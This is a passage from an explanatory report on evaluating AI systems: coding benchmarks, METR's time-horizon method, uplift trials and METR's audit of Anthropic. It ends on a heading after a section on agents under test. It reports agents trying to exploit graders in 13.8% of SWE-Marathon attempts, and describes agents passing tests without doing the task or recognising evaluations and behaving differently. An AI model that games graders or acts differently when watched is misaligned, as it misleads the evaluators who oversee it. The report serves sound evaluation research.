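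METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after criticism. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was somewhat artificial because the issues were old, the usual automatic checks weren't available, and some maintainers may have recognised the human patches. The study covered only 95 of the 500 tasks and no model released after 2025. METR found some evidence that the gap was widening, but that evidence mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

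One of METR's side results is compatible with OpenAI's audit, although the two seem to conflict. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, while METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests. Even when a test is too strict, a patch that fails it may be wrong anyway.

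### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether maintainers would merge an agent's patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asked more than 20 open-source developers to build tasks from projects they maintain and to write down what a patch would need for them to merge it. Each task took over 40 hours to build. The first version had 150 tasks, with short descriptions that left much for the agent to work out.

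| What the graders check | How they check it |
|---|---|
| The patch works | Run tests, sometimes after a language model has adapted them to the patch's function names and wording |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Run them on the original code, where they should fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limit the files and number of lines it may change |
| The code builds and follows formatting rules | Run the project's own checks |
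| The code is readable and suits the project | Have a language model review it against written criteria |

The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and every other patch is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets. The adapted tests address the fault in the Pylint task, since a patch no longer fails for using a different name.

A blocker can be demanding. One task asks for a helper function that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest the old way. Users would see no difference, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because if somebody later changed where the helper sends its output, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place.

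The objection is reasonable, but another maintainer might not have raised it. METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Lu and colleagues report no human baseline, and METR's result suggests that people would score well below 100%, so it is hard to judge how bad the best model's score of 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks was.

Cognition has already revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run in version 1.1 scores zero if the agent looks up the solution online. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks from more projects, with fixes that change 89% more lines on average. It also added more criteria for thoroughness. For example, if the bug in a task's description also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix both.

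| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The new version separates the models much better. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 11 points to 28.

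Cognition has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, because it both trains coding models and ranks them. The results don't look slanted in its favour, since its own SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth in the new version. A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the tasks, which Cognition keeps private to prevent contamination. OpenAI could audit Verified and Pro because their tasks were public. Epoch AI publishes scores for FrontierCode, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard rather than running its own tests.

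For now, people have to rely on Cognition's own account of how good its grading is. Lu and colleagues claim an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but they describe it inconsistently, in one place as a lower rate of wrongly accepted patches than on Pro and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds than on "other leading benchmarks". The language models that adapt tests and review style could also make mistakes that ordinary tests would not, such as changing a test so much that a real bug gets through.

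Cognition's own checks show that a correct fix is hard to define. A maintainer's approval is a better standard than a set of tests, but maintainers also miss bugs. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle errors. One of Cognition's agents also discovered a security flaw in a project's merged code.

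### Larger programs

Other new benchmarks keep automatic grading and make the tasks much longer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and an agent reads and writes an average of 27 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The best agents solved fewer than 30%. Solving one more task adds five percentage points to an agent's score. Agents tried to exploit the grader or its environment in 13.8% of attempts, even though the designers had reviewed the tests for loopholes.

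ProgramBench, released by the SWE-bench team in May 2026, tests whether models can write substantial programs from scratch. Epoch AI's MirrorCode has a model rebuild an existing program, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens for each attempt. A whole program leaves more room for different designs than a small patch does, and the original is a standard for judging the copy. But a model may have seen the original's code in training. Epoch AI expects the ability to carry over to programs that a model has never seen, and its leaderboard includes some private programs.

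## Long tasks: measuring by human completion time

In March 2025 METR proposed describing models' abilities by the time a skilled person takes to do the same work. This is easier to understand than a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the benchmark's tasks are and isn't comparable with 80% on a different benchmark.

### A unit from outside the test

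*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) criticized benchmarks for saturating too quickly to compare models of very different ability. A test easy enough for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to get some answers right is trivial for the company's o1 (2024), and GPT-2 scores zero on a test that is hard for o1. Percentages from separate tests can't be combined to measure how much models improved in between.

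Kwa and colleagues instead proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon therefore reflects the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its results. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

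### Timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Say which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data to a new format, and write a program that does it (56 minutes) |
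| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve an open-ended engineering problem in machine-learning research |

A program scores every task. Models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything that took a person more than a minute, so their scores on HCAST and RE-Bench did not show which model was better. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to solve this problem.

For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the length is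 √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes.

RE-Bench tasks have no defined endpoint, so people did as well as they could. METR therefore treated each of these tasks as eight hours long and counted a model as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They still had no usable times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated those times.

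### From success rates to a horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times. A program then fitted a curve to the model's results:

p = σ( β (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The program chooses h and β to match the results as closely as possible. This is the same curve that Chatbot Arena uses for its ratings, except that the model's opponent is now a task. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate:

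horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Putting both into the formula gives 15 = 59 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is very close to 1. With β = 1, the curve simplifies to p = 59/(59 + t), where t is in minutes:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
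| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

A 50% time horizon is based on average success across many tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

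### The seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, and the points fell close to a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). If the trend continued, models would be able to do a month's work (167 hours) sometime between late 2028 and early 2031.

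That forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the horizons. The horizon of o1 was 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, models would need one more doubling, or about seven more months, to reach 167 hours. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would need nearly five more years. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the trend than in any single horizon, because a suite that happened to contain easy tasks would inflate every model's horizon. They cautioned that the trend could change. The doubling time estimated from 2024 models alone was around three months, but there were too few of those models to rely on the estimate.

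The chart became one of the best-known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it, often to suggest that models could soon replace many knowledge workers.

### The suite runs out

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But people had completed only five of these long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

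A model's measured horizon depends on which tasks are in the test, even though the unit, human completion time, comes from outside it. When METR changed its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

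Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March considered that much too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

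The interval was so wide because the 50% point depends on tasks that a model often fails, and few of those remained. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are ten that take 16 hours. A curve through those two success rates gives these horizons:

| Successes on the ten 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 28 hours |
| 7 | 141 hours |

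Two more successes raise the estimate almost ninefold. Above 50%, the program has to extend the curve beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in its slope make a large difference there. METR's real estimates use far more tasks and are steadier, but they have the same weakness.

In a technical note that March, METR (2026) showed how easily the estimate for Opus 4.6 could change. If the model had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have *fallen* from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve would have been steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting program that had inflated recent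 models' horizons by up to 20%.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Two successful attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study. Kwa and colleagues put a Google software engineer's pay at $143.61 an hour, so the wages would come to about $460,000. Failed attempts would add to that. Only 286 of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks produced a usable time, so the total could easily pass a million dollars. Running the models is much cheaper. More than 80% of their successful runs in the 2025 study cost less than a tenth of what a person's work would have cost at the same hourly rate.

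In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

METR introduced a new set of harder tasks in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At the original seven-month doubling time, horizons would grow a little over threefold a year, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would have become only about eight hours by then. The comparison is not exact because the tasks changed, as they did in January.

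METR also gave models work that requires judgement, and they were weaker at it than at coding. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

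The difference is probably related to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, works best when a program can check the answer. METR's time horizons also depend on tasks that a program can check, so they measure the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same coverage, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models struggled with them.

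### Whose time?

A horizon also depends on whom METR times. In an early experiment, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long because they first had to learn how the code worked. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

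METR accepts this and recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Its tasks are self-contained, which reduces the advantage of experience. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the unit less appealing, because an employer who reads that a model can do "a day's work" is likely to imagine a day's work by someone who already knows the job.

Another problem is that counting only successful attempts can underestimate how long a task takes. Suppose ten people try a task, three finish in two hours, and seven give up after five. METR would record a length of two hours, although most needed more than five. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

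Other errors work in the opposite direction. METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the tasks that seem longest tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure how large the effect is.

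ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every human completion time is overestimated by a factor of c, every time horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, this moves every point up by log c, so the slope of the trend line, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time.

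ErnestScribbler identified one possible error of this kind, that more skilled people may have worked on the harder tasks, but lacked the data to test it. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

### Whether time tracks difficulty

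The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This holds well over the whole original suite, where the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates on different tasks.

METR's formula treats each doubling of a task's length as the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

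Their version predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's on all twelve of their measures. The differences were largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to expect new tasks longer than 30 hours to follow the same straight line as the existing ones. They also doubt that such tasks will be easy to build and time.

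The assumption is weaker outside software. METR accepts the criticism that its tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little relation between how long people took on questions about videos and whether models succeeded. A video can take a person an hour to watch even when the answer is easy for a model to find, so a horizon in hours means little for these questions.

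### Half the time

A model that fails half its tasks may still be useful to someone who can easily check its work, but most jobs require a higher success rate. In the 2025 study, horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

METR replies that the choice of 50% hardly affects the trend. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but that estimate relies on the part of the curve that fits worst, since models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them.

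This is a good defence of using the 50% horizon to track progress, but the 80% figure is more useful to an employer deciding which tasks to hand over.

### Clean tasks and real work

Tasks that a program can score tend to be tidier than real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, rarely penalize a single mistake, and don't involve working with anyone else. To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 signs of messiness, such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these signs and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional sign lowered models' success rates by about 8% compared with what the task's length predicted.

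METR also found that models had improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both groups had risen by about 40 percentage points since the start of 2023. This suggests that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth, but none of the study's tasks were as messy as writing a research paper. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result, for example when maintainers decide whether they would merge patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

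The day after METR's November update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticized METR's horizons by comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their models' performance on internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend extrapolated from the chart.

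The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam inferred the models' METR horizons from a separate index of benchmark results. It may also depend on whose completion times each company used. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own experienced staff would take, the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap. But it would not explain the slower growth. That is a more serious challenge to METR because the trend is the result that has held up best under reanalysis.

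## Uplift studies, staff surveys and outside audits

Developers have also used benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published safety policies that name dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or doing AI research without people. In these policies, the companies promise stronger safeguards for any model that might have such an ability. For years, their main evidence that a model lacked one was a low score on a test of an easier task.

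### Low scores as evidence of safety

A model that could replace an AI researcher could certainly repair a broken training program. So if a model can't repair the program, it can't replace the researcher. Failing such a test sets an upper bound on a model's ability. The test can leave out most of the job, as long as anyone who could do the job would pass. Testers have to try hard to make the model succeed, because it may fail with poor tools and pass with better ones.

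A high score proves much less, since repairing one program is a small part of research. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it only 10%. If the new model fails, the chance drops from 10% to about 0.6%. A year later, models without the ability also pass 95% of the time, so if the chance for the next model starts at 10%, it stays there whether the model passes or fails.

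Tests of hacking ability reached this point in early 2026. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, of which Anthropic runs 35. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of them on the first try, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100%. Anthropic had already written in Opus 4.6's system card, the technical report released with the model, that it could no longer use existing cyber benchmarks to track progress.

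Epoch AI gives this saturation as one reason why some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was in fact much better at developing exploits, which are ways of using a security flaw to attack a system. (Some comparisons had also used an early version of it that really was close to GPT-5.5.)

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Outsiders would not be able to check such tests for faults, as with FrontierCode's private tasks.

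### The Opus 4.6 survey

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous AI research were also saturated by the time it assessed Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

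METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen this answer, so the risk could have been substantial even if every respondent had ticked it.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic sent those five follow-up messages and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had changed their minds. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure, but it objected to questioning only the employees whose answers implied more risk. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no. The form also told employees that Anthropic would use it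 to rule in or rule out ASL-4, a higher risk level in its safety policy, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. Evidence from a model's public use can't help a company decide whether to release that model.

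Better wording and more respondents would fix some of these faults. A survey can also cover the whole of a researcher's job, which no benchmark did. But METR had already tested whether programmers could judge how much AI helps them, and the results made it doubt that employees could.

### Developers with and without AI

An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without AI. In METR's first randomised trial, published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, so every developer worked both with and without it. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

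The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The sample was small and the developers knew their code unusually well, so the result is weak evidence about programmers in general. It is much stronger evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

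In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

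METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than these figures suggest. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

A few such omissions can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has three tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it, and seven that take 10 hours each without AI and 9.5 with it. AI would reduce the total from 130 hours to 72.5, a saving of 44%. If the developer leaves out the first three tasks, the trial will find a saving of 5%.

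METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Timing the tasks had become harder too, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. The underlying problem is that people who will work without AI become harder to find as it becomes more useful.

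METR published its data, so others can check the analysis. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's explanation, because developers said they were leaving out tasks of that kind.

### A biology trial

Uplift studies are especially important in biology, where the main worry is what an amateur could do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The novices attempted tasks that together resembled a method for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

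Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the four differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, one of the four, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group.

These results show that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, even though they did well on biology benchmarks. The results are less useful as an upper bound on how much the models helped. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

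### Tests built from real work

Other evaluations give models work that people do for a living. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. A task might ask for a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and comes with any files the job requires. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

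The best model in the original study was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored lower, so the benchmark evidently didn't favour the company that built it. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

GDPval resembles Chatbot Arena, but its judges know the work and spend more than an hour on the average comparison. One pass through the 220 public tasks therefore requires over 220 hours of professional time. Two expert graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time. The tasks are still better defined than most jobs, because the model gets complete instructions and doesn't have to find out what a client wants.

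OpenAI avoided this limitation by recording what happened when its researchers gave agents their own work. It published the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
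| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Such a change can bias the completion rate, a problem that a fixed benchmark doesn't have. Suppose that in March half the tasks were easy and half were hard, and that agents completed 40% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 23%. If researchers then stopped assigning the hard tasks, the rate would rise to 40% without any improvement in the agents. The bias could also go the other way, since people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

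OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The researchers didn't have to estimate their own speed, but the choice was hypothetical.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In an outside audit, an independent evaluator examines a company's own records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the investigation and held roughly 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased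 models themselves.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. So the part of the audit that readers can examine still depends on benchmarks, some of which are close to saturation.

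METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number in informal Slack polls. On average, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the lower estimate. If AI speeds up a share s of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

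1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

When s is 55%, this comes to about 2. The remaining 45% might include waiting for training runs to finish, which a faster programmer can't shorten.

The audit also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Its public risk report in August said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

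Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

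METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

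### Whether they can replace benchmarks

The methods have different practical strengths:

| Method | Time and cost | Who controls the evidence | Can outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 survey | Quick and cheap | Anthropic | No |
| METR's developer trials | Months, plus developers' pay | METR | Yes, if they can recruit people |
| Biology trial | A summer in a laboratory with 153 people | The research team | Yes, at similar expense |
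| GDPval | Over an hour of expert time per comparison | OpenAI | Partly, using the 220 public tasks |
| OpenAI's task record | Cheap, since the work happens anyway | OpenAI | No |
| METR's assessment | 11 weeks, about 28 weeks of one person's work | Anthropic | No |

The methods that outsiders can repeat tend to be slow. Hong and colleagues published their biology results about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released several stronger models. METR started its formal review of the February risk report on 6 March and published the review on 8 May, when Opus 4.6 had been public for three months. A company deciding whether to release a model next week can't wait for studies like these. The quicker methods depend on records that belong to the company, which has a commercial interest in the results.

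Audits and trials take longer than running an existing benchmark, but building a new benchmark is also slow. METR's assessment took about 1,100 hours of staff time, assuming a 40-hour week. Timing people on fifty new 32-hour tasks would take METR roughly three times as many hours. An audit can also cover models that a company uses internally but has not yet released. A slow trial can show how much a quick test overstates or understates what people achieve. That finding remains useful after the tested model is obsolete, although it has to be checked again as models change.

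Privacy is harder to defend, but audits can be made less private. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication. In November, METR described only a right to redact, and METR was free to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis without publishing any secrets. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI support putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should see the full report.

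For now, these methods are better at correcting a company's safety case than at replacing the tests it used to rely on. METR found a badly worded survey in May and an understated speedup in November, but both times the models were already in use. Faster or more open studies would help catch such errors sooner. But if models do have the abilities that the safety policies warn about, an accurate study would reveal them, so even better studies couldn't restore the reassurance that the old tests gave.

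## Agents that exploit or recognise the test

An agent being tested gets a computer with tools and files, sometimes an internet connection, and may work for hours. This allows two kinds of failure that tests with fixed questions and written answers did not have. An agent can satisfy the grader without doing the task, for example by finding the answer in a file the designers forgot to remove. Models learned the shortcuts in reading-comprehension data from training examples, but an agent can discover a new shortcut during a test. An agent can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use.

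### What a pass proves

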